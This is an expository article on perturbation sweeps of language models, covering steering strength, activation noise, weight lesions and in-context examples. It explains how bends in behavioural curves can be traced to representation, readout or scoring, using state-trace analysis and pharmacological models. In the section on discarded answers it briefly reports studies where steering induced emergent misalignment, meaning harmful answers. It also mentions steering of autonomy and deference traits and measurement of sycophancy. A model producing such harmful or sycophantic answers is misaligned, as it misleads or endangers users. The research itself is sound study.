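# Measuring inside a language model at each perturbation strength to explain the shape of its behavioural curve

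## Graded tests of language models and the quantities that can be read inside them

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. One common way to study such a model is to change one thing in steps, hold everything else fixed and record how the model's behaviour responds. The strength of the change, in a stated unit, is the dose. Repeating the same test over a series of doses is called a perturbation sweep, and the plot of test score against dose is the behavioural curve, known in pharmacology as a dose-response curve.

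These curves often bend. Behaviour may hardly change over the first few doses, shift sharply over a narrow range and then level off or fall back. The steep part may mean that something inside the model changed abruptly, but a gradual internal change can also produce a bent curve, because the model turns its internal state into probabilities through a nonlinear function and the experimenter then turns answers into a score. Experimenters can distinguish these cases by recording an internal quantity, a number computed from the network's intermediate values, at every dose and comparing it with the behaviour.

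### From prompt to score

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) showed statements to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and asked it yes-or-no questions about whether it would say such things. An answer could match a given persona, such as a psychopath, or not.

The model is a transformer, like most current language models. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a correction and adds it to its input. The running sum is called the residual stream, written h(ℓ) after layer ℓ. The prediction of the next token depends only on h(L), the residual stream after the last layer L, at the final position of the prompt. Everything computed up to and including h(L) is the model's representation.

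Next comes the readout. A final normalisation rescales the vector: in many models it divides h(L) by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, so that a vector twice as long gives practically the same result. The output matrix W, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, then produces one number per token, the logit:

z = W · norm(h(L))

The softmax function converts logits into probabilities that sum to one:

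p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum over all tokens j

The remaining steps turn the model's output distribution into a score. A program picks a token, either the most probable one (greedy decoding) or a random draw from the distribution. A person or a program then judges the answers, discards unusable ones and averages the scores of the rest. Bigelow and colleagues could skip most of these steps because they took the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly from the logits, which isn't possible in a test with free-form answers.

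### Four kinds of dose

Steering acts on the residual stream directly. The experimenter averages the activations for prompts that show some concept, subtracts the average for prompts that do not, and adds the resulting steering vector v back in during a new prompt:

h(ℓ) ← h(ℓ) + αv

In steering, the dose is the multiplier α, called the steering strength. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived the effect of increasing α in a simplified model that has an output matrix and a softmax but no layers after the steered vector. Every logit is linear in α, yet most token probabilities rise, peak and fall. A token's probability rises only while the slope of its logit exceeds the probability-weighted average slope of all logits, and that average increases with α.

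Random damage is a cruder method that can be applied to activations or weights. Activation noise adds random numbers to the residual stream, with their standard deviation as the dose, while weight damage alters the model's parameters. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) multiplied weights in one layer at a time by 1 + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. They varied both σ and the share of the layer's units that received noise. They tested LLaVA 1.6, which accepts images, on pictures that the intact model named correctly. Correct naming fell from 96.5% at the mildest setting to 0.6% at the harshest, crossing 50% where the product of σ and the damaged share reached 0.73. Averaged over intensities, the model correctly named 71.9% of the pictures after damage to the last layer and 20.2% after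 damage to the first.

The number of examples in the prompt can serve as a dose too. Bigelow and colleagues gave their model up to 128 question-and-answer pairs in keeping with a persona and found that the probability of a matching answer followed an S-shaped curve. They also steered the model at the same time, and one formula described both doses together. With N examples and steering strength α,

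log-odds of a matching answer = aα + b + γN^k

where a, b, γ and k are fitted constants and k is below one, so that each further example adds a little less. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated with the model's actual probabilities at r = 0.98. The formula holds within a limited range of α, roughly −3 to 3 for some personas and half that for others, and breaks down beyond it.

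Wording is the least tidy of the four, but it sometimes contains a number that can be varied. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a prompt from a user who had taken Tylenol, a painkiller, and changed only the dose. Anthropic, which makes the model, reports that as the dose rose towards lethal levels, an internal measure of "afraid" went up and one of "calm" went down. *From Stories to Features* (2026) repeats the test on three open models with doses from 1,000 to 9,000 mg. It adds a control prompt about a number of steps, because an internal measure might respond to any growing number.

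More often, the experimenter strengthens the wording of the prompt, and the dose then has no unit. *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses five increasingly insistent prompts about the same image. Treating such steps as evenly spaced, or even as correctly ordered for a given model, is an assumption. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) measures how far a user's opinion sways a model, and in four of nine models the effect did not rise with the user's stated confidence. Small changes in phrasing can matter more than the intended dose. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) compares twelve independently written ways of pressing a model on factual questions with one standard script. For one small model, Qwen 3.5 4B, the rate at which answers collapsed ranged from 22.2 percentage points below the rate under the standard script to 8.3 above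 it. The steepness of a curve means little with such a dose, because the experimenter chose the spacing. A rise followed by a fall is more informative, provided the steps are in the right order.

### Probe, logit difference and logit lens

A probe is a small model, usually linear, that an experimenter trains to detect some property in the activations. The training data are activations from prompts with and without the property, and the result is a weight vector w and an offset b:

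probe score = w · h(ℓ) + b

In two dimensions, a probe with weights w = (0.5, −1) and bias b = −0.2 gives the activation h = (4, 1) a score of 2 − 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 69%. Steering at the same layer with vector v and strength α adds α(w · v) to the score, so the score at that layer is a straight line in α whatever the later layers do with the change. *From Stories to Features* uses measurements similar to a probe score, taking the cosine of the angle between the residual stream and a concept's vector at the last token before the answer.

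The logit difference compares two rival answers at the model's output:

Δ = z(yes) − z(no)

If "yes" has a logit of 3.2 and "no" has a logit of 1.2, the difference Δ is 2.0 and "yes" gets 88% of their combined probability. Doubling Δ to 4.0 raises that share only to 98%. When the two answers are the only candidates, Δ equals the log-odds, which Bigelow and colleagues found to change linearly with α. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that Tan and colleagues had already plotted a logit difference against steering strength in 2024.

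The logit lens applies the model's own readout too early. It takes the residual stream after some intermediate layer and treats it as if it were the last:

z(ℓ) = W · norm(h(ℓ))

Suppose that after layer 20 of 40 the lens gives 1.1 for "yes" and 1.6 for "no". The difference is −0.5, so "no" leads there even though "yes" wins by 2.0 at the end. At the last layer the lens gives the model's actual logits, but at early layers it can mislead because those layers may not use the format that the output matrix expects.

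Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, computed six measures of the shape of LLaVA's probability distribution over about 32,000 tokens at every setting of weight damage. One of them, spectral flatness, is closer to 1 when the probability is spread more evenly. It averaged 0.271 for correct names, 0.385 for related but wrong words ("dog" for a cat) and 0.831 for invented words. The measures changed smoothly as the damage increased, while the answers passed from one category of error to another. Because the measures describe only the model's output, they cannot show in which layer the flattening began. The program had to save the distribution right after the first pass through the network, before generating further tokens overwrote it.

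### Picture-naming errors as clues to the damage

Clinicians have long used the errors of patients with aphasia, the loss of language after a stroke, to infer the site of the brain damage. The same group at the University of South Carolina applied this idea to language models. In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) compared the errors of a damaged LLaVA with those of patients. In *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) then tested whether the damage to the model could be inferred from its errors alone.

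They varied three settings of the weight damage described above: which of the 40 language layers was damaged, the share of its units affected (eleven values from 0 to 100%) and the noise level σ (eleven values from 1.0 to 2.0). For each of the 4,840 combinations, the model named the 175 pictures of the Philadelphia Naming Test, a standard clinical test, using greedy decoding. A classifier that agreed with expert labels 89.2% of the time sorted the answers into seven categories, including correct answers, several kinds of wrong word and no response. A second neural network, the inverse model, then estimated the three settings from a profile of 166 features for each combination.

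Across ten independently trained inverse models, the estimates explained 57% of the variance in the share of damaged units and 32% of the variance in noise. The layer was much harder to identify. The inverse models identified it exactly in 14.8% of cases, against 2.5% for guessing, and came within five layers in 77.6%, against 27.5%. One limit on this accuracy is that 440 of the 4,840 combinations in the grid have no damaged units, so the model is intact and the layer cannot be inferred.

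Even the five-layer neighbourhood depends on more than the error rates that a behavioural curve would normally show. Yang and colleagues retrained the inverse model with fewer features, twenty times for each set:

| Input to the inverse model | Exact layer | Within five layers | Damaged share, R² | Noise, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven response rates only | 4.9% | 35% | 0.545 | 0.246 |
| 50 features, including answer text and output probabilities | 13.7% | 74% | 0.596 | 0.345 |
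| All 166 features, including measures of word meaning | 14.7% | 78% | 0.572 | 0.326 |

R² is the fraction of variance explained. With the seven rates alone, the estimate of the layer was off by 12.6 layers on average, while the estimate of the damaged share was almost as good as with all the inputs. Part of the jump in the second row may come from the output probabilities, which are already an internal quantity. We can't tell how much they contributed, because the comparison adds them at the same time as statistics on the wording and vocabulary of the answers.

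In the second half of the experiment, the researchers applied the estimated settings to a fresh copy of the model and gave it the same pictures. The new error profile closely matched the old one (cosine similarity above 0.85 and correlation above 0.90) in 81.4% of the 4,840 cases. Matches were not significantly more common when the estimated layer was correct than when it was wrong (p = 0.27). In a further run, the unaltered procedure succeeded 79.9% of the time. Choosing the layer at random lowered this to 62.8%, and replacing the estimated intensity with the overall average lowered it to 42.4%.

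So damage of the right intensity in an arbitrary layer reproduced the original errors in well over half of the cases. Yang and colleagues attribute this to redundancy between layers, but they acknowledge that richer features might have revealed the location, and they tested only one model. The errors did carry some information about location, since the inverse models identified the damaged layer exactly in 36.1% of cases when it was among the first three, against 12.3% when it was in the long middle stretch.

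Each profile came from a single combination of settings, and the researchers did not try to recover a layer from a whole behavioural curve, which would contain more information. It still seems unwise to infer a location from a curve's shape when similar errors can come from such different layers. Several mechanisms can also, as a formal matter, produce exactly the same curve.

Steering produces curves that are just as hard to interpret. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports three different shapes for five traits of one model. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew with the steering strength α up to a sudden cliff. Eagerness to use tools got worse at middle values of α before the model settled into a new pattern at high ones. For the other two traits, a higher α only suppressed the usual behaviour. How well the underlying probes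 fit did not predict which shape a trait would show. In *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026), the share of answers that a program could parse dropped to 72% in one set of tests and 77% in the other at the strongest dose, so the last point of each curve covers only those answers. If such a curve flattened at its end, the cause could be in the layers, in the softmax or in the missing quarter of the answers, so explaining the shape requires finding the step between the perturbed activations and the plotted score at which the curve bends.

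## Splitting a behavioural curve into representation, readout and scoring

A perturbed model goes through the same steps at every dose, so its score is one function applied to the result of another. For a question with one right and one wrong answer, the chain runs

d → z → m → p → s

where d is the dose, z an internal quantity such as a probe score, m the logit difference in favour of the right answer, p the probability of that answer and s the plotted score. In one line,

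s(d) = S(P(M(z(d))))

z(d) describes how the representation responds to the dose. M turns z into a logit difference m, P is the softmax, which for two answers reduces to the sigmoid p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and S is the scoring. If the experimenter measured z at the last layer, M and P together are the readout. If z comes from an earlier layer, M also includes the layers in between.

The chain depends on the assumption that two states of the network with the same z also give the same m. This may well be false, since z is one number computed from several thousand, but an experimenter can test it by checking whether different kinds of perturbation that lead to the same z also give the same m.

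### Why behaviour alone cannot fix the stages

Write F for everything that happens after z, so that s(d) = F(z(d)). Take any strictly increasing function g, and define a new internal curve and a new later stage:

z*(d) = g(z(d)) and F*(y) = F(g⁻¹(y))

Then at every dose

F*(z*(d)) = F(g⁻¹(g(z(d)))) = F(z(d)) = s(d)

The later stage undoes the change g made to the internal curve. The two systems differ inside but have exactly the same behavioural curve, so testing more doses or more prompts would never distinguish them. If z and F both increase, one choice of g makes z* a straight line and leaves all the bending to the later stage. Another makes z* equal to s, so the later stage leaves its input unchanged.

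Pharmacologists have lived with this problem for decades. A drug acts on tissue in two steps: its molecules bind to receptors, and the bound receptors then produce a response. Black and Leff's *Operational Models of Pharmacological Agonism* (1983) gave each step its own parameter. KA is the drug concentration at which half the receptors are bound, and KE is the concentration of bound receptors that produces half the maximum response. With R for the total concentration of receptors, A for the concentration of the drug, Em for the largest response of which the tissue is capable and τ = R/KE, the two steps combine into

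E = Em · τA / (KA + (1 + τ)A)

This curve levels off at Em · τ/(1 + τ) and reaches half that height at A = KA/(1 + τ). It therefore yields two numbers, while the model has three unknowns. A tissue with Em = 100, KA = 10 and τ = 9 and a tissue with Em = 180, KA = 2 and τ = 1 both level off at 90 and reach half that height at a concentration of 1. At that concentration, 9% of the receptors are bound in the first tissue and 33% in the second.

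*A critical re-evaluation of the slope factor of the operational model* gives two remedies: fixing one of the parameters beforehand, or fitting several curves together from tissue with different receptor densities. In the example above, removing half the receptors halves τ, and the two tissues then have different maxima, about 82 and 60. This works because Black and Leff assumed a particular form for the second step. In the older and more general theory that *Systematic errors in detecting biased agonism* describes, the response is an unspecified monotonic function of the stimulus, and the proof above applies in full. Even the operational model allows some variation in shape, because its general form, set out in *A Complementary Scale of Biased Agonism for Agonists with Differing Maximal Responses*, includes an exponent n that makes the curve steeper when it is above 1.

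Experiments on open language models have a large advantage over those in psychology, because the softmax is a known formula and the experimenter wrote the scoring program. Once the experimenter has recorded m at every dose, everything from m onwards is arithmetic, and only the part before m still needs interpreting. Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, describe the corresponding functions in psychology as practically unknowable, because nobody can directly observe the formula that turns a person's mental state into a response.

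### Adding up the slopes

By the chain rule, the slope of the behavioural curve is the product of the slopes of its stages:

ds/dd = (dz/dd) · (dm/dz) · (dp/dm) · (ds/dp)

Taking logarithms turns the product of the stages' slopes into a sum, so the change in the curve's log-slope between two doses is the sum of the changes at each stage. This is convenient for analysing a bend, because a bend is a change in slope. A linear stage has the same slope at both doses, so it contributes zero however steep it is.

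Suppose a model has m = d − 4, so its logit difference rises by one per unit of dose. Exact-match scoring, which is common, counts an answer as correct only if every token is correct. If the answer has five tokens, each independently correct with probability p, then s = p⁵. The table gives the values at three doses.

| Dose d | m | p | Score s | dp/dm | ds/dp | ds/dd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
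| 1 | −3 | 0.047 | 0.00000024 | 0.045 | 0.000025 | 0.0000011 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.031 | 0.250 | 0.31 | 0.078 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.784 | 0.045 | 4.1 | 0.186 |

Between d = 1 and d = 4 the behavioural curve becomes about 68,000 times steeper, a rise of 11.1 in the natural logarithm of the slope. Scoring accounts for 9.4 of this rise, since the slope of p⁵ is 5p⁴ and p grew by a factor of 10.5. The sigmoid in the readout accounts for the other 1.7. The representation contributes nothing because m changed linearly throughout. Someone who saw only the scores, which are 0.1% at d = 3, 3% at d = 4 and 53% at d = 6, could easily conclude that an ability had suddenly appeared.

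From d = 4 to d = 7, the readout and the scoring have opposite effects on the curve's steepness. The sigmoid is levelling off and contributes −1.7, while scoring still contributes +2.6, so the curve is slightly steeper at d = 7 than at d = 4. As a result, the score climbs fastest at d = 5.6, although the probability of each token climbs fastest at d = 4. A researcher who took the steepest point of the score as the "critical dose" would choose a dose at which nothing special happens inside the model.

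The decomposition needs measurements of p or m and would hardly work on scores alone. At d = 1 the model gets a full answer right about once in four million attempts, so the score in any realistic experiment would be zero, which has no logarithm. The same problem arises wherever a stage is perfectly flat. Noise causes a milder version, because small errors in a nearly flat stretch become large errors in the log-slope.

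A second system shows why recording m matters. Its logit difference stays at −4 until d = 4 and then jumps to +4. Under greedy decoding, the model gives the right answer whenever m is positive, so both this jump and the steady ramp of m = d − 4 produce a score of 0 below d = 4 and 1 above it. But between d = 3 and d = 5, the logit difference goes from −1 to +1 in the ramp and from −4 to +4 in the jump. The abruptness arises somewhere before the softmax in the system with the jump, while greedy decoding creates it in the system with the ramp. Measurements at d = 3 and d = 5 alone still could not distinguish a true jump from a very steep ramp between them, so the experimenter would need closely spaced doses around 4.

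### The units of the dose and of the internal quantity

All of this depends on treating m = d − 4 as a straight line, and whether it is one depends on the units. This seems to me the most serious objection to the method, and I don't think it has a complete answer.

Suppose that d is the logarithm of some more basic dose x, as it would be in a sweep that multiplies the dose by a constant factor at every step. Then x = e^d, and

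p = x / (x + 54.6)

which is a hyperbola, like the binding of a drug to its receptors. Plotted against x, the probability has no S-shape at all. It is steepest at the very start and flattens from there on. In the sum of log-slopes between the same two doses, the representation now contributes −3 instead of 0, and the total falls from 11.1 to 8.1. A representation that had nothing to do with the bend is now working against it, although nothing in the model has changed.

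The internal quantity raises the same difficulty. Suppose a probe's raw score equals m. If the experimenter records the raw score, the sigmoid's 1.7 counts towards the readout. If the experimenter first converts the score into a probability, as many probes do by default, the recorded quantity equals p and the 1.7 counts towards the representation. Plotting the logarithm of the behavioural score changes even the scoring share, from 9.4 to −2.4. Rescaling by a constant factor or adding a constant leaves the shares unchanged, because it shifts the log-slope equally at every dose, but any nonlinear change of units alters them.

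Bigelow and colleagues do have a theoretical reason to prefer log-odds. In their Bayesian account, a persona's log-odds are the sum of a term for the evidence in the prompt and a term for the model's prior belief. Steering changes only the prior, so a given steering strength adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the prompt contains. If different kinds of effects add up on only one scale, that is a good reason to use it. But here the reason comes from a fitted model that breaks down at large steering strengths.

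The unit of dose is even less settled. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, fed the output of OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini back to it as input for 30 steps, inserted a piece of text partway through and checked whether the loop ended in a different cluster of similar texts from an otherwise identical loop without the insertion. The dose was the number of inserted tokens. Kaplanski treats this number as a stand-in and suggests that a better unit would be conditional surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each inserted token. A short, surprising text might then count as a larger dose than a long stretch of boilerplate. This remains a hypothesis because Kaplanski had not stored the probabilities. Kaplanski proposes testing it by fitting the curves in both units and comparing how close together the thresholds of different models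 and texts are in each.

*Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026) already measures dose in bits. The experiment blocks a model's most likely tokens at the start of a word, so that it must use another, and the dose is the extra surprisal of the replacement. If the most likely token had a probability of 1/2 and the replacement 1/16, the dose is 4 − 1 = 3 bits. The dose for a whole text is the sum of these amounts, and dividing it by the number of interventions makes models with different tokenisers comparable.

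Measuring perturbation strength in surprisal instead of tokens can change the order of texts along the axis. Both measures increase as a single text grows longer, but fifty predictable tokens at half a bit each total 25 bits, while ten odd ones at six bits each total 60. Kaplanski's results also suggest that neither unit is enough. Inserted text that fitted the conversation raised the share of diverted loops to 54% at 200 tokens, while off-topic text left it at 22% to 26%, about the level of background noise. Token counts cannot explain that difference, and surprisal probably can't either, since the off-topic text was presumably more surprising.

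Neuroscientists have sometimes avoided part of the problem by expressing the internal quantity and the behaviour in the same unit. Britten, Shadlen and colleagues (1992), in *The Analysis of Visual Motion*, trained three monkeys to judge the direction in which a cloud of dots was moving. The dose was the percentage of dots that moved together while the rest jumped at random. On the same trials, the researchers recorded from 216 single neurons in a brain area that responds to motion. They matched the size, speed and direction of the display to each neuron's preferences, and compared how well the neuron and the monkey could each tell two opposite directions apart. For most neurons the two were very similar, and a single neuron typically accounted for both the monkey's threshold and the shape of its behavioural curve.

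That is close to the ideal experiment, with internal and behavioural curves from the same trials at every dose. But two curves can have the same shape even when the measured neuron is only one of many that carry the same signal. Cohen and Newsome describe an apparent paradox in the earlier findings: a few neurons would be enough to explain the monkey's performance, yet a single neuron's random variation from trial to trial is only weakly related to what the monkey does.

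### What a change of units leaves alone

Some features of a curve, such as a reversal, don't depend on units as long as changing units preserves the order of the values. If z rises and then falls, so does g(z) for every increasing function g, and stretching the dose axis doesn't remove the turn. We can therefore find the stage where a reversal arises without choosing units. If the score rises and then falls while z keeps rising, the reversal arises after z, as in the simplified steering model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues.

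Kaplanski found a reversal in the recursive loops. In a version of the experiment that kept the whole conversation in memory, the strict measure of success was the share of loops that, at the last step, were still in the cluster the inserted text had pushed them into. This share was 51% at 1,500 tokens, 32% at 2,000 and 41% at 3,000. A looser measure on the same runs, the share that ended anywhere outside the starting cluster, stayed between 74% and 79%. Kaplanski attributes about half of the dip to timing, because the strict measure took its reference point when the text in view was mostly the insertion. When the loops ran for another 50 steps, the dip shrank from 14.3 to 3.9 percentage points, with a confidence interval that included zero. Stretching the token axis cannot remove the reversal, but the reversal still seems to come mostly from the scoring.

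A stretch of the curve that is exactly flat also stays flat when the scoring changes, but a nearly flat one may not. Bigelow and colleagues report that with many examples in the prompt, behaviour is close to its ceiling at every steering strength. This ceiling comes from scoring behaviour as a probability. Near it, a shift in log-odds that would be obvious in the middle of the range barely changes the probability. To call a stretch flat, an experimenter has to compare the change across it with the variation between repeated measurements of the same quantity.

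If the score is flat in this stricter sense while z keeps changing, a later stage is removing the effect of that change. A score that changes while z is flat in the same sense depends on something z does not capture, so z alone cannot explain the curve. Both inferences hold in any units.

### One curve for every kind of perturbation

The most useful test that needs no units is state-trace analysis, which Bamber introduced in psychology in 1979. It checks whether one hidden variable is enough to explain how two measures change together. The method plots the two measures against each other instead of against dose.

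Ashby and Bamber give the example of a cannon. The experimenter varies the angle of the barrel, the weight of the powder and the weight of the ball, and records the ball's greatest height, its time in the air and the distance it travels. With v for the vertical speed at the muzzle and w for the horizontal speed, in metres per second, and neglecting air resistance,

height = v²/19.6, time = v/4.9, distance = vw/4.9

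Height and time both depend only on v, so when height is plotted against time, every shot falls on the curve height = 1.225 · time², whichever of the three things the experimenter changed. Distance also depends on w, so when distance is plotted against time, each barrel angle has its own curve. Shots that differ only in the amount of powder lie on the same curve.

For a language model, the two measures are the internal quantity z and the score s, and the things to vary include steering strength, activation noise and the number of examples in the prompt. If s depends on the perturbation only through z, then s = F(z), and the points from all these sweeps must fall on a single curve when s is plotted against z, even though z may respond to noise and to steering in completely different ways. If steering to z = 1 gives the right answer 73% of the time but noise that leads to the same z gives it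 55% of the time, then z leaves out something that affects the answer. Changing the units of z or s doesn't affect this test, because it stretches the axes without splitting or merging curves.

Suppose one hidden variable θ determines both measures, with z = a(θ) and s = b(θ). If a is strictly monotonic, it has an inverse, so θ = a⁻¹(z) and s = b(a⁻¹(z)), which is a function of z alone. Ashby and Bamber extend this to any number of measures. With r hidden variables and at least r measures, the points fill an r-dimensional surface, so a third measure makes it possible to distinguish two hidden variables from three or more.

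The test is uninformative if it uses only one kind of perturbation or takes z too close to the output. Sweeping a single dose traces out a curve whether or not z has anything to do with the behaviour. The logit difference determines the probability of a two-way answer by definition, so those two always fall on one curve. Bigelow and colleagues come close to the test when they describe steering and in-context examples with one formula, but their log-odds come from the same "Yes" and "No" probabilities that define the behaviour. A proper test would plot those probabilities against a quantity from an earlier layer, for both steering and in-context examples.

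The curve does not have to be monotonic, although many users of the method assume it does. *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* gives the usual reasoning, that a plot that rises and falls means either that there is more than one hidden variable or that the monotonicity assumption was wrong. Ashby and Bamber regard the assumption as unnecessary. In a well-known model of how people sort objects into categories, shifting attention towards one feature steadily improves performance on one task, while performance on another peaks when attention is evenly divided. Only one variable changes, and the plot is a single curve that rises and falls. An experiment that covered only one side of the peak would make the curve look monotonic. Since token probabilities can rise and fall under steering, a test that rejected a single-variable explanation whenever the curve was non-monotonic would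 often reject a correct one.

Dropping the monotonicity assumption makes a single curve harder to reject. If the curve is assumed to rise, one reliable pair of points is enough to reject it, provided the point with higher z has lower s. Without that assumption, the experimenter has to show that the points lie on two separate curves and that no missing points would connect them. A small pilot sweep for each perturbation would help the experimenter choose doses that cover the same range of z.

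The mathematics also requires that small changes in the hidden variable produce small changes in the measures. Ashby and Bamber call this arguably the strongest of their conditions, because it could exclude models that change abruptly at a critical value. Such models are rare in psychology, but many perturbation sweeps of language models are meant to study sudden switches. Greedy decoding, for instance, breaks the condition by construction. The plot is then a step, and the question is whether every kind of perturbation flips the answer at the same value of z.

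*Multiple latent variables but functionally dependent output mappings*, a study of face recognition, points out that several hidden variables can produce a single curve if the experiment always changes them together or if both measures combine them in the same way, so a single curve doesn't establish that there is only one hidden variable. The study suggests checking this by repeating the analysis with a different experimental factor. For a language model, that would mean adding a new kind of perturbation, since steering with two similar vectors might well change the same internal variables in the same proportions.

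The test also can't show how many mechanisms are involved. Ashby and Bamber prove that, apart from plots with horizontal or vertical stretches, any plot from a model with one system could equally have come from a model with several, and vice versa. Their construction replaces a single system that produces the value y with two systems that produce −y and y³ + y. The model's response is the cube root of their sum, which is again y. Likewise, if steering and noise fell on one curve, that would not show that they act through the same circuit.

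A dissociation is a case in which a change of conditions affects one measure but not the other. *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind* repeats the claim that many dissociations disappear under state-trace analysis, because they relied on a linear relation between hidden and measured variables. Ashby and Bamber reply that a monotonic curve rules out only double dissociations, in which one measure goes up and the other goes down. I think they're right, because if a probe saturates, the behaviour can keep changing while the probe score hardly moves, and all the points may still lie on one monotonic curve.

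As the saturated probe also shows, state-trace analysis treats z and s as products of some hidden variable, and neither has to influence the other. The ball's height and time in the air fall on one curve because both depend on its vertical speed, and a probe score and an answer could be related in the same way. To find out whether z produces the behaviour, an experimenter has to change z directly and see whether the answers change.

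## Bends that come from scoring

Each step of the scoring can bend a curve even if the internal quantity changes smoothly. But scoring is the easiest stage to check, because anyone with the saved probabilities and answers can score them differently and see whether the bend remains, without running the model again.

### Thresholds, exact matches and rare answers

Greedy decoding can turn a steady ramp into a step, as it did with m = d − 4, and a judge who gives free text a yes-or-no label does much the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a yes-or-no ability through a continuous score Z and a threshold τ:

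A = P(Z > τ)

Suppose a judge rates answers from 0 to 100 and counts those above 50 as showing some trait. The average rating climbs steadily with the dose from 30 to 70, and the ratings at each dose follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The share of answers that count is 2% at an average of 30, 16% at 40, 50% at 50, 84% at 60 and 98% at 70. With a standard deviation of 5, the share rises from 2% to 98% between averages of 40 and 60. The second curve is steeper only because the ratings at each dose vary less. If the judge's ratings still exist, plotting their average instead of the share removes this effect without any new scoring.

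Scoring by exact match over several tokens caused most of the sudden rise in the p⁵ example. It also makes success so rare at low doses that a test can miss it. If each token is right 30% of the time, a five-token answer is right 0.24% of the time, and a 100-question test has a 78% chance of containing no correct answers. The plotted curve then begins with a flat stretch at exactly zero, although zero out of 100 is compatible with any true rate up to about 3%.

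*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) quantifies this delay for answers with k separate fields. If the error per field shrinks as n^(−α), where n is the scale of the model, an exact-match score becomes visible at k^(1/α) times the scale at which a score on one field does. With α = 0.5, an answer with four fields needs 16 times the scale that one field needs.

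### Discarded answers and averaged prompts

Strong perturbations often make a model's answers incoherent, and experimenters usually refuse to count such answers. The effect on the curve depends on the denominator. Here are invented results for 100 prompts at four doses:

| Dose | Coherent answers | Coherent answers with the trait | Share of coherent answers | Share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
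| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 90 | 27 | 30% | 27% |
| 3 | 40 | 20 | 50% | 20% |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 80% | 8% |

The same answers produce either a curve that climbs throughout or one that peaks at dose 2, depending on how they are scored. The last point on the climbing curve, 8 out of 10, is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 97%.

Excluding incoherent answers can make the measured share of answers with the trait rise when no answer has gained it. Suppose 20 of the 100 prompts always produce answers with the trait and the other 80 never do. If a higher dose makes 60 of those 80 answers incoherent, the share among coherent answers rises from 20% (20 of 100) to 50% (20 of 40).

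In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) report misaligned answers as a share of all prompts. They steered a model with a vector built from the difference between that model and a copy trained to write insecure code. An answer counted as misaligned if it was harmful by the benchmark's criterion and a judge rated its coherence above 50. The rate of misaligned answers rose with steering strength at first, then fell at higher strengths, where the output degenerated. Because this rate can't exceed the share of coherent answers, it would eventually fall even if every remaining coherent answer were harmful. The decline is therefore weak evidence that the model had become less inclined to comply.

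*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) reports a more dramatic case. The paper compares how models respond to steering in ordinary chat and when they work through a task with tools. Each comparison began with about 200 items, but Pinto dropped incoherent runs. In one comparison that passed the paper's checks, as few as 8 usable pairs remained at one steering strength. In another, on OLMo-2-7B, which failed the checks, the response with tools rose to 0.995 at a strength of 30 and fell to about zero at 43, after the model's output had collapsed. The S-shaped curve fitted to these points sloped downward, with its midpoint at 37.1, compared with 16.7 in chat. Tools therefore seemed to shift the curve 20.4 units to the right, the largest such shift in the experiment. But comparing the strengths at which the raw curves crossed one half gave a shift of 3.6 units to the left. Pinto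 excluded the case from the main conclusions.

Another option is to stop before the damage gets serious. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) steered a model with individual internal features at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75, and for each feature reported the result at the highest strength that kept incoherent answers at or below 10%. This avoids most of the exclusion effect, but leaves one point per feature instead of a curve. For a full sweep, it seems better to record the logit difference between the two answers at a fixed position on every prompt, which doesn't require a coherent answer. Their combined probability should also be recorded, because a preference for "yes" over "no" means little when the model would almost certainly write neither.

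Averaging over prompts usually has the opposite effect to a threshold and makes sharp changes look gentle. Suppose ten prompts flip from wrong to right at doses 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. The average rises by 10 percentage points at every dose, a straight line, although every single prompt jumps. In general, if prompt i flips at dose t(i), then

average score at dose d = share of prompts with t(i) ≤ d

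so the slope of the average depends on how many prompts have thresholds near d, and the steepness of the individual curves has dropped out. If the thresholds follow a bell curve around dose 5 with a standard deviation of 2, the average is 2% at dose 1, 16% at 3, 50% at 5, 84% at 7 and 98% at 9. An average of logit differences can be just as smooth while the logit difference on each prompt jumps. Only curves for individual prompts can distinguish the two cases.

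### The dispute over emergent abilities

The argument that scoring can produce a bend became well known through a dispute about the size of language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The horizontal axis here is model size or the amount of training, not perturbation strength, and each point on a curve over model size is a separately trained network. The arithmetic of scoring also applies to perturbation sweeps, but findings about how networks differ from each other don't automatically apply to one network at increasing perturbation strengths.

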